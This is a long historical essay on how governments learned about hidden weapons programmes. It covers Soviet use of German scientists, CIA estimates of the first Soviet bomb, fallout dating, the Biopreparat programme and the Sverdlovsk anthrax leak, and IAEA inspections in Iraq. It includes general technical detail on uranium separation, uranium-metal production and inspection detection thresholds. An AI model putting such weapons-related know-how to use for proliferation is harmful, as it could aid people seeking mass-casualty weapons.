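A prisoner, like the Iraqi scientists who worked under threat from Saddam, has good reason to tell those in charge what they want to hear. *Medical Research in Stalin's Gulag* (2016), one of the few studies to look for this effect in camp archives, concludes that administrators forced researchers to produce work that the administrators found agreeable. If a researcher would report success whatever happened, his director cannot learn from his reports whether the work succeeded. A captive might also understate what he could do,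 for fear of becoming too useful to release.

There is little evidence that the Germans deliberately slowed their work. Mick finds that in the early years they kept trying to solve technical problems and complained about slow communications and obstruction by Soviet rivals. A saboteur would be unlikely to ask for such obstacles to be removed, though he might complain about them as cover. The Germans' declarations of loyalty are weaker evidence. In 1948 Manfred Gerlach, an aircraft engine designer, wrote to the interior minister that he had always seen his work as a valuable contribution to repairing German war guilt. Mick doubts such statements because the Germans often made them when asking to go home.

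Soviet managers gave similar problems to separate teams, which helped them check what each team told them. At Obninsk, south-west of Moscow, a German group under Heinz Pose failed to build a reactor that used beryllium to slow its neutrons, while two Moscow laboratories succeeded with graphite and heavy water. In 1950 the government took the Obninsk institute away from the secret police, partly because it had missed its targets. Managers could also compare results with stolen American ones. Years later, American analysts found the Germans' theory of separating uranium by diffusion oddly familiar and traced it to wartime papers by Klaus Fuchs, the Soviet spy at Los Alamos.

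At the first Soviet bomb test, on 29 August 1949, Lavrenti Beria, the secret-police chief who directed the project, telephoned an observer who had seen American tests in 1946. According to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*, Beria shouted, "Did it look like the American one?" When he then rang Stalin, Stalin replied that he already knew, because he had placed his own man at the site. Stalin therefore did not have to rely on Beria's report, just as Beria did not have to rely on the bomb's designers.

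### The estimate of July 1949

American analysts had no observer at the site and almost no published science to read. In its first estimate, in October 1946, the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates predicted the first Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) observes that further analysis made the office's forecasts more precise but less accurate. In the July 1948 *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, the CIA considered mid-1950 "remotely possible" and mid-1953 most probable. It had also learned that "the highest Soviet authority" had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947. This was weak evidence of a late bomb, since Stalin might have been just as impatient with a project that was going well.

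A joint committee of the CIA, the armed services, the State Department and the Atomic Energy Commission kept both dates in its estimate of 1 July 1949. Gordon Arneson of the State Department wrote in a cover note that, for the first time, reliable intelligence supported what had been educated guesses. The committee had proof of a large Soviet heavy-water programme. If the Soviets were using only heavy-water reactors, they could not have enough plutonium before mid-1951. The committee's earlier date, mid-1950, took account of signs that they had finished a plant for extracting plutonium. Arneson added that there were "not even low grade rumors" of the Soviets making reactor-grade graphite or buying it abroad, although he did not rule out a graphite reactor.

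The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* records that the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb came from a graphite reactor in the Urals. The lack of rumours about such a reactor was poor evidence that none existed, because American intelligence could see so little of Soviet industry.

The analysts' larger mistake was to assume that a lack of uranium would hold back the Soviet project, whatever help it got from spies or Germans. They assumed this because Britain and the United States had bought up most of the world's rich ore. Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2% uranium, and prewar geological surveys suggested that the country had little even of this ore. The analysts also based their timetable on the American project, although the Soviets had the great advantage of knowing that a bomb was possible.

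They had good evidence that this assumption was wrong. In January 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium this pure can be used to turn uranium ore into metal, and there was no other plausible use for so much of it. The plant's monthly shipments were enough to make about 60 tons of uranium. Later that year a source obtained shipping papers for three rail cars of the calcium going to Elektrostal, near Moscow, where the German chemist Nikolaus Riehl was making uranium metal.

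In June 1947 the analysts acknowledged that the calcium seemed to point to two plutonium reactors. But they believed that the Soviets had only about 2,700 tons of uranium in stock and in the ground, too little for a project of that size, so they concluded that the programme was going badly and had at most a small pilot reactor. Even by their own figures, the uranium would have lasted more than three and a half years at 60 tons a month. The Soviets were already mining other deposits, in the Urals, that the analysts did not know about.

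The CIA's analysts behaved as if they were too sure of the geology for the calcium shipments to change their minds. Bayes' rule can illustrate this with invented numbers. In this example, the shipments are fifty times as likely if the Soviets had enough uranium for large reactors. An analyst who began with odds of 1 to 9 that they had enough would end at 50 to 9, or about 85%, while one who began at 1 to 999 would end at only about 5%. Henry Lowenhaupt, who worked on Soviet atomic intelligence at the time, blamed hubris. Steury suggests that many of the analysts were scientists used to hard data, who may have been uncomfortable with reports from spies. He also notes that none of the office's roughly eighty estimates between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb.

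The office circulated the same dates again on 24 August 1949, five days before the test. Burr (2009) found that on 20 September, when other American officials already had debris from the explosion, the office repeated mid-1953 as the most probable date.

In October Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, told Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that the estimate had been wrong by only "a few months". This was a fair description of the estimate's earliest date, which was about ten months after the actual test. The committee's chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, then read out the most probable date, which was nearly four years after the test. Unlike Truman in 1943, the legislators could check the director's statement against the analysts' own text.

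### How debris proved the test

The United States nearly had no means of detecting the explosion. Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford describe in *Detecting the Soviet Bomb Joe 1 in a Rain Barrel* how Lewis Strauss, a banker newly appointed to the Atomic Energy Commission, asked whether anyone was watching for a Soviet test and learned that nobody was. In September 1947 the Army gave the job to its air force, and by the spring of 1949 aircraft were regularly carrying filters to catch radioactive dust.

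On 3 September 1949, five days after the test, one of these aircraft flew from Japan to Alaska, and technicians found radioactivity on its filters. This was the system's 112th alert. Natural events had caused all of the previous 111, so the alert alone was weak evidence. On 9 September the CIA's *Report of Surveilance* (1949) still listed volcanic activity and gases from the American plutonium plant at Hanford as possible explanations.

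Chemical analysis ruled these out. Fission produces many kinds of radioactive atom, in proportions that physicists had measured, and each kind decays at its own rate. Half of any quantity of barium-140 decays in about 12.8 days, but half of any quantity of zirconium-95 takes about 64 days. The ratio of barium to zirconium therefore falls as the debris ages. After *t* days, the original ratio has been multiplied by

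2<sup>−*t*/12.8</sup> ÷ 2<sup>−*t*/64</sup> = 2<sup>−*t*/16</sup>

If the ratio is half what it was at the start, the fission happened 16 days earlier. A bomb makes all its fission products in an instant, so different pairs of elements should give the same date. The pairs would give different dates for a reactor, which makes fission products over weeks or months, and a volcano doesn't make fresh ones.

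More aircraft collected samples, the British flew their own missions north of Scotland, and the US Navy found debris in rainwater at Kodiak, Alaska, and in Washington. The private contractor Tracerlab analysed the dust, and Los Alamos separately analysed a sample. The Air Force's detection office concluded that the Soviets had exploded a plutonium bomb between 27 and 30 August. On 23 September Truman announced that there had been an atomic explosion in the Soviet Union.

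The forecasts had failed because each depended on assumptions about ore, industry and how closely the Soviets would follow the American timetable. Interpreting the debris required far fewer assumptions, because only a nuclear explosion could have made it. Beria's guards could keep visitors away from the test site, but the wind still carried dust across the Pacific. According to Burr, the Soviet leaders did not know that the Americans could detect a test. After hiding their progress, they responded to Truman by exaggerating it, suggesting that they had possessed the bomb since 1947.

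Air sampling could prove progress only after the Soviets had tested a bomb. It would have missed any bombs they had built but not tested, and the debris from a test could not show how many more were coming. In the CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (October 1949), analysts inferred from the explosion that at least one plutonium reactor had been running since about October 1948. They still had no information about any large plant for separating uranium-235. By 1951 such a plant had supplied material for the third Soviet test, and nobody in the West knew where it was.

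### Dragon Return

The Germans in the Soviet Union knew something about that plant. American and British intelligence had followed them since 1945, mainly by intercepting their letters home, and prepared to question them when they returned. The effort to identify and track them was called Operation Dragon. Burr dates it to the late 1940s, while Lowenhaupt's *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* dates it to 1951. Dragon Return was the part of the operation that brought them to the West for questioning.

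Soviet censors removed most useful facts from the letters but left in the weather. In 1951 British analysts located the group at Laboratory B by comparing the weather described in about a dozen letters with Soviet weather charts for the same days. Only one stretch of the Urals matched them all. One man had also written that on his way there he rode an underground railway, which only Moscow had, stopped overnight in a large town, then took a five-hour train and a two-hour bus ride. The analysts used railway timetables to work out that the train had gone to Kyshtym, the area of the reactor that had made the plutonium for the first bomb. The letters were good evidence of where people worked but contained almost nothing about their results.

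The Soviets released the German scientists slowly, first moving them to routine work for a few years of "cooling off" so that their knowledge would be out of date. Prisoners of war who had worked with the scientists began returning in the middle of 1954, and the atomic scientists from Sukhumi, on the Black Sea, returned to East Germany in April 1955. British and American officers secretly encouraged the most useful returnees to come west. Several leaders, including von Ardenne and Pose, did not respond, but many of their staff did. Riehl defected when he learned that he could not keep the proceeds of his Stalin Prize. Governments still have reason to keep people with recent knowledge away from foreign questioners, and China limits foreign travel by some of its AI staff.

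The interrogators already knew from the letters who had worked with whom, so they could ask detailed questions. Riehl and others described how Elektrostal made uranium metal. Another group explained the nickel barriers the Soviets used to separate uranium-235. The prisoners of war had known the separation plant only as "Kefirstadt", after the fermented milk people drank there, but the scientists identified it as Verkh-Neyvinsk, in the Urals.

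Secrecy inside the project limited what each witness knew. The Germans from Laboratory B said their radioactive waste came from a place called Teche, but they did not know it had a reactor. The interrogators could work this out because the village had disappeared from an official Soviet directory in 1950 and lay inside the area they had already identified as the reactor site. At Obninsk, Soviet managers were increasingly excluding the Germans from the main work by 1951. The Germans had helped research liquid-metal cooling for reactors but never learned how the research turned out. None of them had worked directly on the bomb.

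Their information was also old, because most had left secret work by about 1952. Even in 1955 they could describe the project only as it had been three years earlier. Paul Maddrell's thesis, *Britain's exploitation of Occupied Germany for scientific and technical intelligence*, rates the locations of atomic plants, laboratories and uranium deposits as the best of what the returning Germans supplied, and calls their assessments of Soviet science expert but out of date. Locations go out of date more slowly than knowledge of research. American U-2 spy planes later photographed many of the sites, and Lowenhaupt thought analysts could not have understood the pictures of the uranium plants without the Germans' help.

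The witnesses may also have overstated their own part in the project. The CIA's *Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program* (1957) concluded that the Germans had "greatly accelerated" every part of Soviet atomic research, but all its information came from returned Germans and Austrians. Its conclusion fit a common American belief of the time that the Russians were backward and depended on a few captured Germans, as Oleynikov's *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (2000) describes. The Moscow Times' *German Role in Developing Soviet Nuclear Program Revealed in Newly Released Documents* (2019) quotes the more moderate view of Oleynikov, who had led a group at a Russian nuclear weapons centre, that the Soviets could have built the bomb without the Germans but got it sooner with their help. Oleynikov also stressed the value of the uranium the Soviets had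 taken from Germany, about 300 tons.

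## Biopreparat, a weapons programme inside civilian institutes, 1973–1994

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapon. Britain's draft included a way to check compliance, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed it when they negotiated the final text, so inspectors had no right to enter laboratories. When the Soviet government ratified the treaty in 1975, it declared that it had no biological weapons, although it had them and was expanding its programme. Much of the new research went to Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories founded in 1973 that passed for a civilian biotechnology organisation.

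### How the work was hidden

Soviet biology was backward at the time because Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics for decades. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with influence in the Communist Party, wanted the country to catch up. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) repeats a remark credited to Ovchinnikov, that party leaders would never pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The quotation may be apocryphal, but former weapons scientists nearly all named him as the man who did most to persuade the leaders. Several thought he had no personal interest in weapons and wanted power and money for his field. The generals did want weapons, so an outsider who had correctly identified Ovchinnikov's motives would have been misled about the programme.

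Each institute had cover stories, which the staff called legends. The story for the surrounding town was that the institute did civilian research, and about 15% of its work was civilian. The story for employees who needed to know more was that it was developing defences against biological attack, which the treaty allows. Very few employees had clearance to know that the purpose was offensive. At the virus institute in Koltsovo, Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 staff had it. Igor Domaradskij, who headed Biopreparat's research council, scoffed at the idea that the others had not guessed the purpose.

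KGB officers told staff, without ever showing them any evidence, that the Americans were also developing biological weapons. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, but for a time afterwards American counter-intelligence fed Soviet spies false reports that it was continuing in secret. No Politburo paper that historians have seen mentions those reports, so they may have had no effect.

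### How large it was

Most figures for the size of the programme come from Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's first deputy director, who defected to the United States in 1992 and became Ken Alibek. According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, he put the total at about 70,000 scientists and technicians. Biopreparat employed some 40,000 people, about 9,000 of them scientists and engineers, while the Ministry of Defence had roughly 15,000 and the Ministry of Agriculture about 10,000. The article counts 47 non-military sites. But Alibek told a congressional committee that he had been responsible for about 32,000 employees and 40 facilities.

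Other estimates are lower, mainly because they count different people. GAO's *Biological Weapons* (2000), a report by Congress's auditors, refers to as many as 15,000 underpaid scientists and researchers at the former institutes. The Arms Control Association's *Building a Forward Line of Defense* gives 5,000 to 10,000 scientists with skills relevant to weapons. It also cites an official who thought about 25,000 former employees posed a real risk of spreading their knowledge, and Alibek's own view that only about 100 could make a weapon from beginning to end. That last group would certainly exclude a technician at Koltsovo who believed the cover story, though the 70,000 might include them.

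According to the Federation of American Scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, the first defector from Biopreparat, revealed in 1989 that the Soviet effort was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. Biopreparat had by then existed for about sixteen years, which shows that a secret shared by tens of thousands of people does not always leak soon.

### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

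One accident nearly exposed the military side of the programme. In April and May 1979 dozens of people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million east of Moscow. Anthrax mainly affects grazing animals, but people can catch it by handling infected animals, eating their meat or breathing in the bacterium's spores. After reports appeared in the Western press early in 1980, Soviet journals explained that people had eaten contaminated meat from an outbreak among livestock south of the city. American officials suspected a military microbiology institute known as Compound 19. They alleged that there had been an accident at a plant mass-producing the bacterium, according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*.

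Either explanation fit what outsiders knew. Anthrax had occurred in the region's livestock since before 1917, and it had killed animals south of the city that spring.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, spent years asking Soviet officials to let independent scientists investigate the outbreak. In 1988 two Soviet physicians who had dealt with it came to the United States and described 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 of the skin. They said that all 64 deaths were among the intestinal cases. Meselson and three colleagues who took part in the meetings thought the account was plausible but that they needed more evidence from autopsies and from the pattern of cases. The account was detailed and consistent, but everything in it had reached the Americans with the permission of the government under suspicion, which would have wanted a consistent account whether or not it was true.

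The investigators finally reached Sverdlovsk in June 1992 and returned in August 1993. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, report that local medical officials told them the KGB had confiscated the hospital records. A more recent review, *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, mentions reports that the KGB destroyed most of them. The team therefore reconstructed the outbreak from other sources. They compared a list of 68 dead, which the Russian government had compiled to compensate families, with names on graves in the part of a cemetery set aside for anthrax victims and with notes pathologists had kept on 42 autopsies. All but one of the 42 were on the list. The investigators also visited families unannounced, unsure whether anyone would talk to them, but Meselson told Brickley, in *Matthew Meselson*, that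 "everybody gave them tea and cake."

Meselson and his colleagues listed 66 people who had died and 11 who had survived. Because the graves and autopsy notes matched the list so closely, they thought it might include everyone who had died. Higher figures have circulated, including about 105 deaths according to witnesses and as many as a thousand in one article.

The families' most useful information was where the victims had spent their days. Five victims had neither lived nor worked in the affected part of the city, but had attended classes for army reservists at a base just south of Compound 19. The classes began on Monday 2 April, and the men went home every evening. If they were infected at the base, it must have happened during the day that week.

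The team knew the homes and workplaces of 66 patients, some of them survivors, and marked on a map where each had probably been during those days. Fifty-seven of these locations were in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three of the other nine patients lived in the strip, and three more had jobs that might have taken them there, such as driving a truck.

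Records from the city's airport showed that the wind blew along this strip, away from Compound 19, for most of 2 April. The first recorded patient fell ill on 4 April. Between the reservists' arrival and that first illness, the wind blew in this direction only on 2 April, and fewer than 2% of the readings for the rest of the month showed the same direction.

The match between the wind and the strip of cases favours a leak from Compound 19 over tainted meat by roughly 20 to 1. If spores escaped, the wind had to be blowing along the strip. If meat caused the outbreak, the wind was irrelevant, and a direction that rare had perhaps a one in twenty chance of occurring on a suitable day, assuming there were several days to choose from. Someone who considered the two explanations equally likely in 1988 should therefore have become about 95% confident in a leak. This calculation leaves out the strip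 itself, which meat also explains poorly. Families eat together at home, so tainted meat should have produced clusters of cases around homes and shops. The cases instead formed a line that became clear only when the investigators mapped them by workplace.

Both explanations predicted livestock deaths, so the deaths helped to decide between them only once the investigators knew where and when the animals had died. The six villages that lost livestock lay on the same line as the human cases, the farthest of them 50 kilometres away. According to the official account, animals began to fall ill in late March, before any people did. The earliest losses with a documented diagnosis of anthrax were on 5 April, the day after the first human case, although there are records of two earlier deaths without that diagnosis. Residents of Abramovo, where seven sheep and a cow died or had to be slaughtered,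 said that nobody there had caught anthrax, though they would have been among the people most likely to eat the meat.

The autopsies supported the same conclusion. Russian pathologists who had examined the victims in 1979 published evidence in 1993 that the victims had inhaled the spores. None of the recorded patients was younger than 24. Meselson and his colleagues could not explain this, though they suggested that older people may be more susceptible. The age pattern gives little support to the official account, since children also eat meat.

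Meselson called the result "definitive proof", and it did settle where the spores came from. But the study did not establish what Compound 19 had been doing, which, in its closing words, "remains to be learned". Officers there said they had been developing a better vaccine, which the treaty permits. The team estimated a release small enough to have come from a laboratory testing vaccines. The map confirmed what American officials had said about the source, but it could not confirm their claim of mass production.

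Russian president Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, said in May 1992 that the KGB had admitted "our military developments were the cause". Alibek later told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. Alibek belonged to the programme's civilian branch, so his account was probably second-hand.

### Pasechnik and Alibek

Pasechnik, who had directed the Institute of Ultrapure Preparations in Leningrad, one of Biopreparat's main research centres, defected to Britain in October 1989. He could describe from his own work how a supposedly medical institute did weapons research, and he knew several other institutes well. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the later inspections, wrote about the case in *Verification Yearbook 2002*, published by the London research centre VERTIC. He says that British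 and American services already had a lot of worrying information by the mid-1980s, but that only Pasechnik's was credible enough to get the attention of senior politicians.

In May 1990 the two governments complained privately to Moscow. Biopreparat helped to write the Soviet denial, and Alibek took it to the foreign ministry. Viktor Karpov, the deputy minister, told Alibek he knew "that none of what is written here is true". The ministry sent it anyway. That month Lev Zaikov, the party secretary in charge of the arms industry, gave President Gorbachev a three-page summary of the programme, and even this contained some false information. Gorbachev at first told Western leaders that he did not know about such a programme and would find out, and later told them that there was none.

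Western officials could check Pasechnik's story against site inspections and a second defector's account. They chose the first four institutes to inspect, in January 1991, because he knew them well, and they compared what they saw with what he had told them. Alibek, who defected the following year, had been on the Soviet side during the inspections and confirmed that his colleagues had deceived the visitors before and during the visits. He had been second in command of Biopreparat, so he knew more about the whole organisation than Pasechnik did. Their accounts were not fully independent, since both men had worked for the same organisation and might have shared its misconceptions, but the equipment at the sites was evidence that did not depend on what either man believed. Curveball's account of Iraqi weapons trailers, which misled analysts in 2002, had failed this kind of comparison.

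Both defectors came from Biopreparat, which limits what they could establish. In an earlier article, Zilinskas says their testimony doesn't cover the part of the programme run by the Ministry of Defence, which he calls larger and more important. Biopreparat's managers learned some of what the military scientists were doing by working and relaxing with them, but they were not cleared to know about decisions at the top. Official records remain closed, apart from some Central Committee papers that have reached Western historians. None of the officers who ran the programme has discussed it except to deny that it existed or that it was offensive.

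Some of Alibek's later claims are disputed. He said that in the late 1980s he took part in a new plan to put biological weapons on SS-18 intercontinental missiles. Historians of the programme say this work began in the 1970s, stalled and was never finished. They add that he did not mention such a missile in his original debriefings, and that American intelligence does not believe it existed. In his memoirs Alibek also suggested that Soviet forces deliberately spread tularaemia, an infectious disease carried by rodents, near Stalingrad in 1942, before he was born. Historians reject the allegation. His evidence is strongest about the organisation he helped to run, where inspectors and other defectors could check it.

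### What the visitors saw

The inspections of January 1991 took months to negotiate, because the two sides had to settle everything from the size of the team to its vaccinations. The Soviet hosts used the time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, they kept the visitors out of some laboratories by claiming these were under quarantine. At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted working on smallpox, and senior officials then contradicted them. At the Leningrad institute that Pasechnik had directed, the hosts said the test chambers were for agricultural projects and some milling machines were for grinding salt. The visitors might have had to accept this if they had only had the machines to go on, but they had also spoken to Pasechnik.

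Soviet inspectors visited four American sites in December 1991. At Pine Bluff, in Arkansas, they found decaying bunkers and derelict equipment from the programme Nixon had stopped, and claimed that the United States was keeping a biological weapons capability in reserve.

Yeltsin's government admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had violated the treaty. In September it agreed with Britain and the United States to allow access at any time to non-military biological sites, and to have working groups consider visits to military ones (Los Angeles Times, 1992). In November a Russian commission investigated the Leningrad institute, with British and American officials as observers, and found nothing wrong. Kelly recalls that the observers ended up asking the questions while the Russian investigators watched.

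The joint teams went to Pokrov and Berdsk in October 1993, and to Omutninsk and back to Obolensk in January 1994. The agreement allowed them four sites, and the Russians defined a site by its legal ownership, so a neighbouring building could be off limits because it belonged to a different organisation. To see it, the visitors had to give up another site on their list. They were supposed to give only 24 hours' notice, but Kelly thought the hosts had clearly prepared for them.

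At Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk the teams nevertheless found large production lines in buildings hardened against attack, safety systems far stricter than the current work needed, and space for equipment to fill weapons. Kelly says all this confirmed the intelligence about Soviet violations after 1975 but was not a "smoking gun".

### Why capacity was easier to see than aims

The treaty is hard to verify partly because of how it defines what it bans. It prohibits biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. A United Nations document repeats those words in the instructions for a group of experts who met in 1992 to look for ways of verifying the treaty. Inspectors can find the quantity by measuring a plant's tanks, but whether it is justified depends on what the owner means to do with it. Several Soviet plants were also standby factories,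 which could make ordinary products in peacetime and switch to weapons in a war. An inspector who watched such a plant making an ordinary product would have seen the work it was really doing that day but learned nothing about the plan for wartime.

Inspectors can learn something about a site's aims from equipment that exceeds what its declared work requires. The hardened buildings and unnecessary safety systems were evidence of this kind, because a maker of vaccines or pesticides would have had little reason to pay for them. But they showed what the designers had intended years earlier. Pine Bluff also still had the remains of the American weapons programme more than twenty years after the United States gave it up. A site's move to legitimate work didn't prove that the people running it had changed their aims either. Obolensk took on such work largely because Russia's economy had collapsed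 and it needed the income.

Refusing access was also weak evidence of a weapons programme. In February 1994 Russian inspectors visited two American sites owned by the drug company Pfizer, which was so worried about its commercial secrets that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene before it would let them in. Since a company with no weapons to hide could resist this strongly, resistance at Obolensk did little to show that the hosts were guilty. Their false explanations were stronger evidence, but the visitors could recognise them as false mainly because defectors had told them what the rooms were for.

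### How the process stalled

Russia had insisted from early on that it be allowed visits in return for every visit to its sites. This kept the process going, but it also turned an investigation of one country into an exchange of accusations. Russia then refused to discuss its military laboratories without detailed rules, including a two-day limit on visits, and asked for access to American and British facilities in other countries. At a meeting in London in April 1994, the British and Americans described their own past programmes in confidence, but the Russians did not reciprocate. They gave a presentation in Moscow that October, but it fell well short of a full account. The process ended with a letter from the Russian foreign minister in April 1996, which the Americans never answered. By then, no Western inspector had entered any of the military laboratories.

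The Western governments did not press as hard as they might have, because they had other business with Moscow that seemed more likely to succeed and did not want to weaken first Gorbachev and then Yeltsin. They also told their own legislators little of what they learned. In April 1994, a British member of Parliament asked about the state of Russia's germ warfare research. The minister replied that he could not reveal it because the agreement allowed the governments to exchange information only in confidence (Hansard, the official record of debates, 1994). A later answer in Hansard gave little more than the number of Russian sites visited and the dates.

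After Vladimir Putin became president, senior Russian officials again said that the Soviet programme had been purely defensive, according to Zilinskas. The treaty's members spent six years negotiating a system of inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001. Kelly thought that the American drug industry's anger over the Pfizer visits had contributed to the rejection. Dando and Whitby (2025) expect that the treaty will eventually need declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemical weapons, but think it is unlikely to get them soon.

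## Iraq, 1981–2003: one weapons programme missed and another wrongly inferred

Unlike the biological weapons treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, provided for inspections. All its members except the five recognised nuclear powers promise not to make nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their civilian nuclear material. Iraq was one of the members that made this promise. Through the 1980s the agency's inspectors visited its main nuclear site, Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the material accounted for, while Iraqi scientists worked towards a bomb in neighbouring buildings and elsewhere. In 2002 American intelligence made the opposite mistake and reported a nuclear programme that Iraq had abandoned in 1991.

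### Counting what a state declares

The agency's checks, called safeguards, worked like an audit. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that a state had to declare every facility that held nuclear material, apart from uranium mines, mills and some waste sites, and keep accounts for each. Inspectors compared the accounts with what they found on the site. For any period,

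opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = material unaccounted for

If a store began the year with 40 kilograms of enriched uranium, received 10 and shipped 15, it should hold 35. If inspectors find only 30, the operator has to explain the missing 5.

Inspectors cannot measure every container precisely, so they take random samples. Suppose an operator has removed a little uranium from 10 of the 100 containers in a store, and inspectors measure 20. The chance that they pick none of the 10 is about 9.5%, so they catch the theft roughly nine times in ten. The agency aims for a 90 to 95% chance of detection with the most sensitive material, and uses seals and cameras to cover the time between visits. It tries to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Critics quoted by Baker say a bomb might need as little as an eighth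 of those amounts.

These methods could not reveal a plant the state had not declared. A state could feed a secret plant with undeclared uranium and still keep perfect accounts of everything else, so good accounts were no evidence against a secret plant. Baker lists the reasons experts give for this gap. The negotiators expected intelligence services to find and report secret plants, and they thought most states could not build one. They also doubted that governments would accept inspectors who could go anywhere, and they knew of no good way for the agency to search.

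### The reactor, the prisoners and the magnets

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor at Tuwaitha, because Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium. According to Physics Today, Iraqi officials later said that Iraq started secret uranium enrichment, and then a weapons programme, because of the strike. This explanation shifts blame to Israel, so the officials might have offered it even if it were untrue.

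Iraq's treatment of two scientists suggests that the regime wanted a bomb before the Israeli strike. In December 1979 the security police arrested Hussain al-Shahristani, a nuclear chemist, and tortured him. Al-Shahristani says that Saddam Hussein's half-brother, who ran the intelligence service, then asked him to help build a bomb. He refused and spent about eleven years in prison, until he escaped during the bombing of 1991. Jafar Dhia Jafar, a British-trained physicist, protested against the arrest, and the police detained him too, for about twenty months. They released him a few months after the strike, and he took charge of the enrichment work, eventually becoming vice-chairman of Iraq's atomic energy commission and a deputy minister. An outsider who had learned of the request to al-Shahristani would have known more about Iraq's aims than the inspectors counting fuel at Tuwaitha.

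Jafar's main method was electromagnetic separation. A machine gives uranium atoms an electric charge, accelerates them and sends them through a magnetic field, which bends their path into a circle. For an atom of mass *m* and charge *q*, accelerated by a voltage *V* in a field of strength *B*, the radius is

*r* = √(2*mV*/*q*) ÷ *B*

The heavier uranium-238 therefore follows a circle √(238/235) times as wide, or about 0.6% wider. If the radius is 1 metre, the two kinds of atom are about 13 millimetres apart after half a turn, and separate pockets can catch them. The United States had used this method during the Second World War, then abandoned it as too inefficient, so few outsiders were looking for it. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* calls Iraq's use of it the biggest shock of the inspections after the 1991 war. Iraq also worked on centrifuges, which spin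 uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms move outwards, but gave them lower priority, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile*.

In November 1990 American intelligence estimated that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear bomb before the late 1990s. The presidential commission's *Case Study* explains that analysts had not detected a formal, coordinated programme. Iraq in fact expected to be producing large amounts of highly enriched uranium by the mid-1990s.

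After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also started a crash programme to make one bomb from the enriched uranium in its reactor fuel, which the IAEA was safeguarding. Inspectors came only twice a year, so Iraq might have had months before they noticed anything missing. The Gulf War stopped the work before Iraq had extracted the uranium.

In early 1991, Iraqi engineers were still completing a weapon design about 120 centimetres across, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium*, and a missile large enough to carry it would not have been ready until 1993. Jafar told inspectors that Iraq had not planned to test a bomb until it had several. The kind of air sampling that revealed the first Soviet bomb would therefore have detected nothing until then.

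### How inspectors uncovered the programme

After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the United Nations Security Council ordered the IAEA to map and destroy the country's nuclear programme, and gave inspectors far wider access than safeguards had. Thome (1992), who had belonged to the agency's Action Team, recalled that its leader began with three senior professionals and two clerks. Their only information about Iraq had come from the twice-yearly inspections.

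Iraq first tried to hide the whole programme. Workers stripped the magnetic equipment out of Tuwaitha and a large plant at Tarmiya and moved it to other sites. In June, satellite images supplied by member states led inspectors to an army barracks, where guards refused to let them in. At Falluja a few days later, inspectors photographed trucks leaving with parts of the separators while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. The photographs were strong evidence because the equipment had few other uses and Iraq had tried so hard to keep it from the inspectors.

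A mission that included the head of the IAEA then went to Baghdad to demand access. On 7 July Iraq's foreign minister wrote to the United Nations that his government had decided to give an account of its "peaceful nuclear programme" (quoted in the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war). Iraq now admitted enriching uranium by several methods but denied doing so for weapons. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Iraq also continued to lie about what the Al Atheer plant was for and where it had developed centrifuges.

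Inspectors could test the technical part of this account by wiping cloths over walls and machinery. A laboratory can measure the proportion of uranium-235 in the microscopic particles the cloths pick up. If that proportion matches none of the material a state has declared, somebody has either enriched uranium in secret or brought it in from elsewhere. Swabs from Iraq carried such particles, which were evidence of enrichment but could not show what Iraq wanted the uranium for.

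The best evidence of Iraq's aims came from its own files. Inspectors searched for them from 22 to 30 September 1991, according to a United Nations chronology. In Baghdad, the team found reports on weapon design. Iraqi officials seized some of the papers, and when the inspectors refused to give up the rest, the officials surrounded them in a car park for four days. Like the German papers in Strasbourg, these reports were written for internal use, and outsiders could reach them only because of a military victory.

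### Hussein Kamel's defection

Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, had directed Iraq's weapons industries and ordered that the nuclear equipment and documents be hidden. In August 1995 he fled to Jordan. Iraq then turned over a large collection of papers and admitted much more, including the crash programme. It also admitted having made 30,165 litres of biological agents before the war. American intelligence had thought the total might be up to 1,000 litres.

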